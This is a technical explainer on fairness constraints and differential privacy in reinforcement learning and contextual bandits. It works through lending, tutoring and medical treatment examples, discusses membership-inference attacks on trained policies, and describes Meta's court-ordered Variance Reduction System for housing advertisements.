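The student data included the true grade whatever the model predicted. A bank that refuses a loan, however, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so each of its records contains the outcome of only one action. Computer scientists call this kind of one-step decision problem a contextual bandit. In 2019, Metevier and colleagues extended the fairness constraints to contextual bandits with an algorithm named RobinHood, which again lets the user define fairness. According to UMass, the team used real data on loan repayment, reoffending and an online tutorial.

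Tutoring is a natural case for equality of return. Suppose a tutoring program showed one tutorial to a random half of its students and another to the rest, and the students then took a test.

| | Group A (80% of students) | Group B (20% of students) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial 1 | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Tutorial 2 | 65% | 62% | 64.4% |

Importance sampling evaluates a policy of showing everyone tutorial 2 separately for each group, giving weight 2 to students who saw that tutorial and weight 0 to the others. If the program must treat all students alike, a learner that maximises the average score picks tutorial 1, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. A fairness constraint with ε = 0.05 rules out tutorial 1 and leaves tutorial 2, which has a gap of 3 points and an average score only 1.6 points lower.

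The same calculation is less reliable for loans. Banks seldom lend at random, so their records may contain no loans to people with low scores, and importance sampling cannot make up for the missing cases. Equal opportunity is even harder to check, because it compares people who would repay, and the bank does not know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's policy search is hard to scale to large data sets with many features, and that requiring a high-probability guarantee can greatly reduce performance. The newer method uses gradient-based training to limit the gap in reward between groups, and estimates both reward and fairness with a doubly robust estimator like the one in the sepsis experiment. This makes training easier, but a user who needs a bound on the failure probability must still run a safety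 test on the finished policy.

The choice of reward matters as much as the choice of fairness definition. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, studied a tutoring system that learns which hint or other help to give after a wrong answer. They evaluated 43,000 such actions and found trade-offs between policies designed for different student outcomes. Two groups could therefore be equal on one outcome and unequal on another. The study compared outcomes rather than groups, so it does not show whether this happened.

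### When a loan changes the next application

A static fairness definition covers only the decision, but the decision also affects the person afterwards. Policy 2 in the lending example approves the groups at equal rates but lowers credit scores in group B, because 235 of its 520 borrowers default. Liu and colleagues showed more generally in 2018 that a rule that satisfies a standard fairness definition can harm the group it is meant to protect. Their analysis covered one round of lending and its effect on borrowers, and assumed that the relationship between a decision and its later effect was known exactly.

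Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, dropped that last assumption. Their algorithm, ELF, learns from records in which someone has measured the later effect I, for example each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision. To protect group B, the bank sets

g = τ − E[I | B],

where τ is the lowest acceptable average. The bank can add a constraint of the same form for group A.

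ELF is a classifier, which predicts who will repay, but it treats each prediction as an action and the later effect as its reward. This allows it to use importance sampling. Suppose that the old model approved half of the applicants in group B at random, and that two years later the approved ones saved 6% of their income and the refused ones 4%. The new model would approve 80%. Approved applicants in the records then have weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and refused ones 0.4. The estimated savings rate is

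0.5 × 1.6 × 6% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4% = 5.6%,

compared with 5% under the old model. If τ is 5%, the estimate of g is −0.6 percentage points. ELF returns the new model only if it also passes a safety test.

Weber and colleagues prove that ELF is Seldonian and that, with enough data, it finds an acceptable model if one exists. In their experiments, ELF reduced long-term unfairness.

In the example, τ is the average outcome of group B in the historical data. As in the marketing experiments, this choice treats an estimate of the old model's performance as exact. With 2,500 people in the group and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points.

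The proof also assumes that a given decision has the same effect on a given applicant whichever model makes the decisions. This assumption may fail if a bank starts lending to many more people in one district and house prices rise, because a refusal then harms an applicant more than it used to. A bank that measures savings after two years also has no data on decisions made in the past two years, and conditions may have changed since the decisions it does have data on. Weber and colleagues point out that having to wait for outcomes makes the usual assumption that conditions stay the same less plausible here than elsewhere. The forecasting method of Chandak and colleagues, described for insulin, addresses gradual change but not sudden jumps.

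### Fairness at every step and over the whole history

If people apply repeatedly, small differences accumulate. Suppose the groups in the lending example apply eight times and the figures in the table stay the same each time. Under policy 1, the average credit score rises by 160 points in group A and by 40 in group B. The gap grows by 120 points, although the bank satisfies equal opportunity every time. Under policy 2, the gap grows by 234 points, although approval rates are equal every time. In reality, the changing scores would also change who gets the next loan.

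Feedback can also affect the data. Thomas and colleagues describe a service that works poorly for one group, so its members start to leave. When the provider retrains the model, the group makes up a smaller part of the training data, and the service may get even worse for the members who remain.

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require fairness at every step while the lender maximises its total reward over the whole history. For demographic parity, the problem is

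maximise E[Σₕ rₕ] subject to Pr(aₕ = 1 | A) = Pr(aₕ = 1 | B) for every step h,

where aₕ = 1 means approval. The policy sees a person's credit score but not whether the person is really creditworthy. The algorithm estimates from past histories how scores change after each decision, and it then solves the problem with a small permitted gap in place of exact equality. It starts with a wide gap, because the estimates are poor, and narrows it as data accumulate. Early policies may therefore be unfair. The theorem guarantees that, after enough histories, the average gap over the steps shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

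k^(−1/3) × √(S × H × ln(S² × H × A × k³ / δ)),

where k is the number of rounds of data collection, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps. Apart from the logarithm, halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds.

The main experiment had five levels of credit score and two of creditworthiness, so S is 10. With two actions, eight steps and δ = 0.05, the expression is still about 0.97 at the last policy update, after 262,144 rounds. The largest possible gap is 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing even then, unless the unstated constant is small.

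The simulation gives more useful evidence. Its initial scores for Black and non-Hispanic white Americans came from real credit data, and the researchers made the lender's reward much more favourable for one group. At a given level of reward, the constrained algorithm produced smaller gaps between the groups than a learner with a penalty for unfairness or one with no fairness term. But the researchers invented the rule for how a loan changes the next score, so the results do not predict what would happen to real borrowers.

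Fairness at every step does not prevent the widening gap in the example above. Deng and colleagues say so themselves, and they attribute the problem to the difference between what the lender is rewarded for and what is good for borrowers. To control the gap directly, a designer can apply the constraint to the whole history:

g = |E[Σₕ Iₕ | A] − E[Σₕ Iₕ | B]| − ε,

where Iₕ is the change in a person's situation at step h. Wen, Bastani and Topcu studied constraints on long-run outcomes in 2021. With ε at 20 points of credit score, both lending policies would fail over eight applications.

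A fairness constraint on the total over the history allows a gap between groups at one step to be offset at another. Suppose the bank approves 60% of creditworthy applicants in group A every year, but in group B approves 40% in the first year and 80% in the second. If group B has the same number of creditworthy applicants in both years, the two groups have equal average approval rates. A constraint on the average therefore accepts this policy, while a constraint at every step rejects it. The stricter constraint seems right where an early refusal is hard to make up for, as with a student loan, because an applicant in group B who is refused in the first year benefits from the higher rate in the second only if they can wait.

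### More than two groups

Most of these experiments compare two groups, but everyone belongs to several groups at once. Checking each characteristic separately can miss a large gap, as in this example, where each cell has the same number of people.

| Approval rate | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Men | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Both sexes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

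Suppose the bank approves women and men at equal rates, and younger and older people at equal rates, but approves older women half as often as younger women. To prevent this, the bank needs constraints on the four combinations of sex and age group. The general Seldonian framework allows any number of constraints, and ELF can handle any number of personal characteristics. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain few people. If the bank divides a δ of 0.05 equally among the combinations, each test may fail with a probability of only about 0.00005.

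The user must also choose ε before seeing how much it reduces reward. The user could instead train policies under many different limits and plot reward against the gap between groups, as Deng and colleagues did to compare algorithms. A bank might find that a limit of 6 points barely reduces reward but a limit of 5 reduces it a lot, and so choose 6. To keep the guarantee, the bank should make the plot from the candidate-selection data and fix one policy and one limit before it runs the safety test.

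### Conflicting definitions, missing labels and levelling down

Critics of fairness constraints point out that the definitions conflict. In the lending example, let t be the approval rate among people who would repay and f the rate among those who would not. Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups. The overall approval rates are then 0.6t + 0.4f in group A and 0.3t + 0.7f in group B, and the difference is

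0.3 × (t − f).

Demographic parity requires this to be zero, so t must equal f. The bank can satisfy both definitions only by lending without regard to who will repay. The student task has a similar conflict, because the gap in prediction errors equals the gap in predictions minus the gap in actual grades. If actual grades differ by 0.3, the gaps in errors and predictions cannot both be within 0.05 of zero.

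Thomas and colleagues reply that a Seldonian algorithm should return No Solution Found with high probability when a user sets constraints that can't all be met. That is better than breaking one of the constraints without telling the user, but it leaves the user to choose between them. Tolerances also make some compromises possible. If approval rates may differ by 15 points, t can exceed f by 50 points, for example with t at 80% and f at 30%. This would lead to 220 more defaults among the 2,000 applicants than policy 1.

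Another conflict is over whether a system may use group membership at all. Deng and colleagues let the policy depend on a person's group, although they say their technique also works without this. Under the definition of disparate treatment common in machine learning, even training a model with access to the group label counts as unfair. The student models did not use sex as an input, but the algorithm still needed to know each student's sex to measure the gap.

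Many organisations do not record group labels and may instead guess them from names or postcodes, which biases the measured gap between groups. With two groups of equal size and labels that are wrong for a random 10% of people, the measured gap is only 80% of the true one, so a measured gap of 5 points means a true gap of 6.25. If the labelling errors are related to the decisions, the bias can be larger and can go in either direction.

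A designer without group labels can still protect groups by setting a minimum for the average outcome of the worst-off fifth of the population. Any group that makes up at least a fifth of the population does at least as well on average as the worst-off fifth, so the minimum protects every such group, including those nobody has thought of. This works for outcomes that vary by degree, such as savings, but not for yes-or-no decisions. If the bank refuses 48% of applicants, the worst-off fifth have all been refused, so their approval rate is zero whichever applicants the bank refuses.

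The most serious objection is that parity can make people worse off without helping anyone. A bank that approves nobody satisfies all three definitions in the lending example. The objective usually prevents this, since the bank wants to make loans, but milder cases can remain. Suppose the tutoring program is now allowed to choose tutorials by group. Without a limit on the gap between groups, the best policy shows tutorial 1 to group A, which then scores 70%, and tutorial 2 to group B, which scores 62%. This 8-point gap exceeds the 5-point limit. The best policy within the limit shows tutorial 1 to only 40% of group A, which lowers that group's average to 67%, while group B still scores 62%.

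The form of constraint that Weber and colleagues use avoids this, because each constraint sets a minimum for one group, and no group can meet its minimum by lowering another's results. If everyone previously saw tutorial 1, the program could require at least 70% for group A and 50% for group B. Choosing the better tutorial for each group then passes and cuts the gap from 20 points to 8. But keeping tutorial 1 for everyone would also pass, so a school that wants group B to catch up must set that group's minimum higher, for example at 60%.

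## Learning from patients without revealing any one of them

The methods described so far learn from detailed records, often about individual people, and checking for fairness also requires data on each person's sex or ethnic group. Even if a hospital keeps its records secure, the policy learned from them is in daily use, and the treatments it recommends may reveal something about the people in the records.

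Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, studied this problem for a system that treats K patients one after another, each over H steps. At every step, the system observes the patient's state, chooses one of A treatments and records a reward for how well the patient responds. It learns from each patient before the next arrives and releases its final policy after the last. Patients are willing to give the system information about their health in exchange for treatment, but they don't want other patients, or anyone who later obtains the policy, to learn this information.

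Simple learning rules can easily reveal private information about patients. Suppose the system gives drug A to everyone in a certain state until somebody reacts badly, and then switches to drug B. A patient who receives drug B and knows that the previous patient received drug A can tell that the previous patient reacted badly.

### What a policy can reveal

Published attacks show that trained policies can leak information about their training environments in less obvious ways. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained simulated robots to navigate maps modelled on real floor plans. The attacker could see which action the policy would take in any situation, but not its parameters. A search program generated floor plans, computed the best policy for each, and recombined the plans whose policies behaved most like the robot's. On average it recovered 95.83% of the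 floor plan. The attack works because a policy can memorise its surroundings. In one example, a robot kept following its old route after the researchers removed all the obstacles.

This attack reveals where the robot trained, not any one person's record. The attacker also knew the reward and the possible situations and actions. A membership attack is closer to the medical problem, because it tries to determine whether a given history was in the training data. If a policy learned only from patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that a person's history was in the data is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

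In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) carried out such an attack using only the behaviour of the finished policy. They trained similar policies on histories they knew, then trained a classifier to recognise which histories had produced a policy's behaviour. On three simulated control tasks, the classifier was right more than 84% of the time for single histories and 97% for groups of histories. Policies that had collected more reward during training were more vulnerable.

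Robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations show the same link between skill and leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures leakage by how often an attack ranks a training example above one from outside the training set, so random guessing scores 0.5. For one model, the paper reports a rise from 0.50 before training to 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and about 0.92 later. Stopping early is a poor defence because after 1,000 steps the robot succeeded at only 60% of its tasks, compared with about 70% later. None of these experiments used medical records, so they show that policies can leak, but not how much a treatment policy would.

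### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy limits such leaks whatever method the attacker uses. Let U be a sequence of patients and U′ the same sequence with one patient replaced by somebody else. An algorithm M is differentially private if

Pr(M(U) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(U′) ∈ E) + δ_priv

for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs. The privacy parameter ε sets how much one person can change the probabilities, and smaller values mean more privacy. The allowance δ_priv is usually tiny, and it is zero in most of the results below.

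Suppose an attacker knows everything about all the other patients and thinks it equally likely that the remaining patient does or doesn't have a certain disease. With δ_priv at zero, seeing the output can make the attacker at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if ε is 1, and 99.3% sure if ε is 5, which is hardly any protection.

Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If the system learns that a drug works badly for smokers, anyone who knows that a patient smokes can infer that the drug will probably work badly for that patient. But they could have inferred almost the same thing if the patient had never taken part.

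Standard differential privacy defeats the purpose of a treatment system, because the system's output includes the treatment each patient receives. Suppose patients with an infection need an antibiotic and the others should not have it. Replacing an infected patient with an uninfected one can change the probability of any treatment by a factor of at most e^ε. If the system treats both kinds of patient correctly with probability p, then p can be at most e^ε times 1 − p. This limits p to 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1, however many patients the system has learned from. *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2020) cites a general proof by Shariff and Sheffet that losses under standard differential privacy must grow in proportion to the number of patients.

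### Joint and local privacy

Vietri and colleagues therefore leave a patient's own treatment out of the comparison. Let M₋ₖ(U) be the final policy together with the treatments of everyone except patient k. Joint differential privacy requires

Pr(M₋ₖ(U) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M₋ₖ(U′) ∈ E)

for every k, every set E and every pair of sequences that differ only in patient k. The system can now respond fully to patient k's symptoms, as long as those symptoms have little effect on what anyone else sees. The protection holds even if all the other patients compare notes, or lie about their symptoms to provoke a revealing answer. It fails if patient k makes their own treatment public.

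The definition covers patients who came before patient k as well as those who came after. Vietri and colleagues explain why with a system that publishes a running count of patients with some condition and hides the true count by adding one random number, drawn at the start. Suppose the random number is 3.4 and the true count is 40 after patient 99. Patient 100 has the condition and patient 101 doesn't, so the system publishes 43.4 after patient 99 and 44.4 after patient 101. Either figure alone reveals little, but if patients 99 and 101 compare figures, they can see that the count rose by 1 and, since patient 101 doesn't have the condition, conclude that patient 100 does.

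Joint privacy still requires patients to trust the system, which sees their raw data. Garcelon and colleagues point out that its owner could use the same data to train other algorithms with no protection at all. Their alternative is local differential privacy. The system sends its current policy to the patient's own device, which applies it to the patient's true symptoms and sends back only a randomised summary. For any two histories X and X′, the summary must satisfy

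Pr(M(X) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(X′) ∈ E).

| Form | What one patient's data may barely affect | Whom it protects the patient from |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone's treatments, including the patient's own | Anyone who sees the treatments |
| Joint | Other patients' treatments and the final policy | Other patients, even acting together, and users of the policy |
| Local | The message from the patient's device | The system and its owner, as well as other patients and users of the policy |

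Joint privacy suits a hospital, which has to hold its patients' records anyway. Local privacy makes more sense for a phone app whose users have no reason to trust the company behind it.

### Noisy counts and wider margins

The algorithm of Vietri and colleagues, PUCB, works with a finite list of S states. Before each patient arrives, it does the following.

1. For every combination of state, treatment and step, it looks up how often the combination has occurred, the total reward that followed, and how often each next state followed. It uses only noisy versions of these counts.
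2. From the noisy counts, it estimates the return for each treatment, working backwards from the last step.
3. It adds a margin to each estimate to allow for error.
4. It chooses the treatment for which the estimate plus the margin is highest.

Step 4 is optimistic. A treatment with few records has a wide margin, so the algorithm tries it to find out how good it is. SPIBB avoids such treatments because it learns from existing sepsis records and cannot experiment. PUCB can experiment, but some patients receive worse treatments while it learns.

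The noise must still hide each patient's data when someone subtracts one published count from another. PUCB does this by adding noise to a tree of partial sums. Adding fresh noise to every count would also prevent simple subtraction, but each patient's data would then enter thousands of published numbers, each revealing a little about that patient. For eight patients, the tree has a noisy total for each patient, for each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, for each half and for all eight. The count after seven patients is the sum of three noisy totals, for patients 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Each patient's data enter only one total at each level, and a tree for 10,000 patients needs only about 14 levels.

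With 20 states, four treatments and five steps, there are 8,800 counts. Dividing the privacy parameter among them all would require enormous noise. But each patient passes through only five combinations of state, treatment and step, so the noise can grow with the number of steps rather than the number of counts.

The margin has one part for chance variation among patients and one for the noise:

(H + 1) × √(2 ln(K/β) / (n − E)) + (1 + SH) × (3E/n + 2E²/n²).

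Here n is the noisy number of visits, E is a bound on the size of the noise and β is a small failure probability. If n is below 2E, the algorithm uses a margin of H, the largest possible return. When n is large, a hundredfold increase in visits makes the first part of the margin about ten times smaller and the second about a hundred times smaller, so privacy has less effect on the margin as data from more patients accumulate.

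The effect of the privacy noise may take a long time to fade. With ε = 1, 10,000 patients and a failure probability of 1%, the published formula gives an E of about 53,000. No combination can then reach 2E visits, so every margin stays at its maximum and the algorithm learns nothing. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) later gave a bound on the noise that is about ten times smaller here, but still far larger than the 125 patients who would pass through an average combination.

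The proof of privacy has two parts. First, the noisy counts satisfy standard differential privacy, and so does anything computed from them, including the sequence of policies. Second, each policy is like a notice on a public billboard, where patients find their own treatment by looking up their own state, which nobody else sees. A known result, the billboard lemma, shows that such a system satisfies joint differential privacy.

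### What privacy costs

Researchers measure the cost by regret, the return lost because the system did not use the best policy from the start:

Regret = Σₖ (J(π*) − J(πₖ)),

where π* is the best policy and πₖ is the policy for patient k. If the best policy has an average return of 4 and the system starts with one that has 3.5, the first patient adds 0.5 to the regret. A system that learns well has a regret that grows more slowly than the number of patients, so the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

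Vietri and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with joint privacy there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of the order of

H√(SAK) + SAH/ε.

The first term is present even without privacy, and privacy adds the second. With 20 states, four treatments, five steps and 10,000 patients, the first term is about 4,470 and the second is 400/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Privacy therefore adds about 9% at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it adds 4,000, which nearly doubles the total.

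The second term arises because a private algorithm needs enough patients to hide each one. Suppose two treatments have success rates that differ by α. Swapping which treatment is better changes the outcome for about αn of n patients. Each changed outcome can alter the probability of the algorithm's final choice by a factor of at most e^ε, so the choice can reverse reliably only if αnε is large enough. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of 1/(αε) patients for privacy and 1/α² to overcome chance. If the success rates are 10 percentage points apart, privacy requires about 10 patients at ε = 1 and 100 at ε = 0.1, while overcoming chance requires about 100 at either value.

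These figures describe the least that privacy could cost, and no algorithm has been proved to achieve it. The best proven bound for a table of states comes from Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, and is of the order of

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³/ε.

In the example, the privacy term is 200,000/ε. Regret cannot exceed 50,000, which is five points for each of 10,000 patients, so at ε = 1 the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative at about 44,000 patients, but the privacy term becomes smaller than the bound's other term only after 4 million. At ε = 0.1, that takes 400 million patients. Qiao and Wang are right that privacy's share of the regret bound becomes negligible in the long run, but few hospitals will treat enough patients for that to happen.

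Local privacy causes more error because every patient's device adds its own noise. The table shows the typical error in one count of visits at ε = 1, using the noise levels from Chowdhury and Zhou.

| | 10,000 patients | 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits per combination | 125 | 12,500 |
| Typical noise, joint privacy | 800 | 1,300 |
| Typical noise, local privacy | 2,100 | 21,000 |

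With a million patients, the noise is about a tenth of the average count under joint privacy, but still larger than the average count under local privacy.

Garcelon and colleagues prove a lower bound for local privacy of the order of

H√(SAK) / min(e^ε − 1, 1).

At ε = 0.1, this multiplies the regret by about 9.5, regardless of the number of patients. In the example, the regret is about 42,500 out of a possible 50,000. This figure is only an illustration, because the theorem needs at least seven steps for 20 states and four treatments. Joint privacy at the same ε less than doubles the minimum regret for 10,000 patients and raises it by only 9% for a million.

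Simulations show the same pattern. Chowdhury and Zhou, and later Qiao and Wang, used a standard test problem in which a swimmer must swim against a current to reach a large reward. Over 20,000 and 50,000 runs respectively, the extra regret from joint privacy levelled off, while the extra regret from local privacy remained high. But the problem has only six states and two actions, and Chowdhury and Zhou tuned the width of the margins instead of using the exact values from the theory. If a hospital tuned the width on its own patients' data, its privacy guarantee would have to cover the tuning too.

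Regret adds up average losses, so it can be low even when a few patients are severely harmed. Wider margins also lead the algorithm to try doubtful treatments for longer, so stronger privacy for everyone can increase the risk to early patients. A hospital would need a separate constraint on harm to prevent that.

### Results up to 2026

Much of the progress since 2020 has come from improving the proofs. Chowdhury and Zhou found that the original regret analysis of PUCB had treated noisy estimates as the true values. They believe the correct bound has an extra factor of √S in its first term, where S is the number of states. For 20 states, this factor is about 4.5. Their own algorithm avoids it. The mistake did not affect PUCB's privacy guarantee.

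Qiao and Wang then reduced the first term further by basing the margins on the variance of the estimates, as the empirical Bernstein bound did for marketing. This had been difficult because noisy counts can be negative, and the probabilities computed from them may not add up to 1. Their algorithm first replaces the noisy counts with nearby ones that give valid probabilities. This step doesn't use the patients' data again, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

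All these algorithms need a table of states, which is impractical for patients described by many continuous measurements. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026) gave the first guarantee for a much broader class of models. Its algorithm starts with a set of candidate functions, each of which predicts the return of every treatment in every situation. It gives each function a score that combines its fit to past histories with a bonus for optimism, then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(c × score). High-scoring functions are much more likely to be chosen, but a single patient can change each score only slightly. A smaller c gives more privacy but makes the choice less reliable.

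Each draw uses up some of the privacy budget, so the algorithm makes a new one only after every batch of patients. Larger batches require fewer draws but leave the system using an outdated policy for longer. With the best batch size, regret after K patients grows as K^(3/5), compared with K^(1/2) without privacy. Halving the average regret per patient therefore takes about 5.7 times as many patients instead of four. The algorithm has to score every candidate function, and He and Zhou tested it only in a small simulation, so it is still far from being a private method for training large neural networks.

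He and Zhou also examined two earlier claims that private algorithms for simpler, linear models could achieve a K^(1/2) rate without first learning how states change. Both proofs relied on a property that fails once noise enters the calculation. They report that the K^(1/2) rate holds for a different kind of linear model, in which the algorithm estimates how states change.

Standard differential privacy can work again when applied to a different output. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) studies one-step decisions and applies the guarantee to the complete sequence of released policies. A policy is a rule for all patients, so it can be private even though the treatment it gives a particular patient depends on that patient's symptoms.

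Theory for learning privately from stored records is less developed. Qiao and Wang describe their related work, in which an algorithm lowers the estimated value of treatments with few records, as a cautious learner should. But the analysis assumes that every combination of state and treatment occurs often enough for the noise to be negligible, which is unlikely in hospital records. Suppose each sepsis patient contributes 14 four-hour blocks. Replacing one patient can then change the counts by 28 in total, and the standard noise for ε = 1 would make a treatment that nobody received appear at least 20 times in about a quarter of cases. A rule that trusts any treatment with 20 records would therefore be useless.

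Language models raise the same issue, since prompts and people's judgements of the answers may be confidential. He and Zhou cite a membership attack on the preference data used to train such models. Their paper includes an algorithm, with the same K^(3/5) rate, for problems in which actions have deterministic results and the only reward comes at the end. This resembles writing an answer word by word and having someone rate it. However, the algorithm learns from numerical rewards, so it doesn't cover Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF, which learn from comparisons between two answers.

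Anyone using such a method must also decide which data count as one person's. The protection weakens when somebody contributes more than once, because the values of ε add up. A patient whose five visits are each protected at ε = 0.1 has a combined ε of 0.5. An annotator who compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each protected at ε = 0.1, has a combined ε of 100, which gives practically no protection. To protect the annotator, the algorithm must treat all of their comparisons as one record and add enough noise to hide them together.

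### Why nobody can test privacy on held-out data

A limit on low blood sugar or unequal approval rates describes a policy, so a safety test can check it on held-out data. Privacy also depends on what the algorithm would have done with other data, so testing the policy it returns can't establish privacy. Suppose one algorithm ignores all its records and always returns a textbook policy π. Another looks up whether the mayor has HIV, and returns π if so and a slightly different policy if not. If the mayor does have HIV, both algorithms return π, so every constraint function g has the same value for both, and any set of test patients would fare equally well under both. Yet the first algorithm is perfectly private (ε = 0), while the second reveals the mayor's diagnosis to anyone who knows how it works.

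The two kinds of guarantee therefore have different forms:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Pr(a(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(a(D′) ∈ E) + δ_priv for all neighbouring D and D′ and all E.

A high-probability guarantee allows the algorithm to return a bad policy for a few unlucky draws of the data set D. Differential privacy compares what the algorithm would do with two data sets that differ in one person's data, and it must hold for every such pair, including data sets that will never occur.

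Running the algorithm many times on two neighbouring data sets can expose a violation but can't prove that none exists. Even for 100 patients with a single yes-or-no fact each, there are about 10³⁰ possible data sets, too many to test. Tests can also miss rare outputs. An algorithm that prints one patient's full record once in a million runs is not differentially private for any ε if δ_priv is zero, but 100,000 test runs would miss this about 90% of the time.

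Attacks also cannot confirm a privacy guarantee. If half of the histories in a membership test come from the training data and the algorithm has ε = 1, an attacker judging one history at a time can be right at most 73% of the time. A success rate of 84% would therefore disprove the claim that ε = 1, but a rate of 55% would not confirm it, because a better attack may exist.

Privacy therefore restricts which algorithms a designer may use, and the designer must prove that an algorithm qualifies. The advantage of this proof over the others is that it needs no assumptions about the patients. The privacy guarantee holds even if patients lie, differ from future patients or change over time, or if their next state depends on their whole past, whereas the regret bounds fail in these cases.

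The privacy proof must cover everything that depends on the data. If an engineer looks through the raw records to decide how to group patients into states, that choice can leak information about them. The answer No Solution Found can also leak information, so the safety test itself must be private.

Mistakes in such a proof are easy to overlook. Vietri and colleagues set the amount of noise in PUCB by arguing that replacing one patient changes the visit counts by at most H in total, because each patient makes H visits. But the replacement removes H visits and can add H different ones, so the total change can be as large as 2H. By that count, the published noise guarantees only 2ε, and an attacker could become 88% sure at a stated ε of 1, instead of 73%. Doubling the noise would repair the guarantee without changing the order of the regret bound.

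## Meta's housing advertisements: fairness and privacy in a deployed system

Most of the fairness and privacy methods described so far have run only on stored records or in simulations. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deployed a learned policy with a fairness objective and differential privacy for housing advertisements throughout the United States. It did so because of a lawsuit the U.S. government filed on June 21, 2022, which alleged that Meta's housing advertising system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, in violation of the Fair Housing Act (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*).

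An advertiser chooses a target audience, such as adults near a certain city, but Meta's software decides which of these people see the advertisement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the complaint alleged that this software used information related to sex and race to predict which advertisements were relevant to whom, so housing advertisements reached a different mix of people from the one the advertiser had targeted. Meta denied wrongdoing. In a settlement that the court approved on June 27, 2022, it agreed that housing advertisements would no longer use a tool that found people similar to a given group. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which brings the mix of people who see each advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it.

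### What the settlement limits

The central quantity is the delivery variance,

V = ½ Σ_g |p_g − q_g|,

where p_g is the share of an advertisement's showings that go to group g, and q_g is that group's share of the eligible audience. V is the smallest share of showings that would have to move between groups to make the two mixes equal. It has nothing to do with variance in the statistical sense. If the eligible audience is half women and 60% of showings go to women, V is 10%.

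With more than two groups, advertisements with the same variance can treat a small group very differently.

| | Eligible audience | Advertisement 1 | Advertisement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Black | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 21% | 18% |
| Other | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| Delivery variance | | 10% | 10% |

Both advertisements just meet a limit of 10%, but Black users receive only a third of their share of the second one.

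Each user's weight in the eligible shares is the number of advertisements they saw in the previous 30 days. Sources differ on which advertisements count. Guidehouse, the firm that reviews Meta's compliance, cites the settlement and counts only housing advertisements in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) count advertisements of every kind. The difference matters if earlier delivery was skewed. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman saw twice as many housing advertisements in those 30 days as each man. If only housing advertisements count, women make up 67% of the eligible audience, so an advertisement shown to women 67% of the time has a variance of zero.

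In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many advertisements must stay within the limits, and the court ordered Meta to meet those figures. The requirements rose in stages during 2023 to these final levels.

| Delivery variance | Advertisements with at least 300 showings | Advertisements with more than 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| By sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| By sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
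| By estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| By estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

As a constraint function, the upper right entry is

g = 0.917 − share of advertisements with V ≤ 0.10.

Up to 8.3% of the larger advertisements may exceed the variance limit by any amount for sex, and up to 19% may do so for race, so no single advertisement has to meet the limit.

### A controller that changes bids

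When a space for an advertisement opens on a user's screen, the eligible advertisements compete in an automatic auction. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta's system intervenes. Normally each advertisement's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a score for the user's experience. For housing advertisements, the system multiplies the first part:

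total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score.

If the advertiser's bid is 4, the quality score is 1 and the best competing total is 6, the bid needs a multiplier of 1.25 to match that total. Meta uses one fixed multiplier for all increases instead of calculating one for each auction. It used past auctions to choose a value that would lift a housing advertisement to the top about 40% of the time.

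The controller decides when to apply the multiplier. It receives two inputs:

- a list of numbers that summarises the user's activity, taken from a model that predicts clicks on advertisements
- the direction of the advertisement's latest measured variance for each group, that is, whether the group has received too many or too few showings.

The controller can either raise the bid or leave it alone. In a second version, instead of leaving the bid alone, it can lower it by a fixed multiplier, which is small enough to push the advertisement to the bottom of the auction about 85% of the time. The controller receives only the direction of the variance, so it reacts the same way to a gap of 1 point as to a gap of 20.

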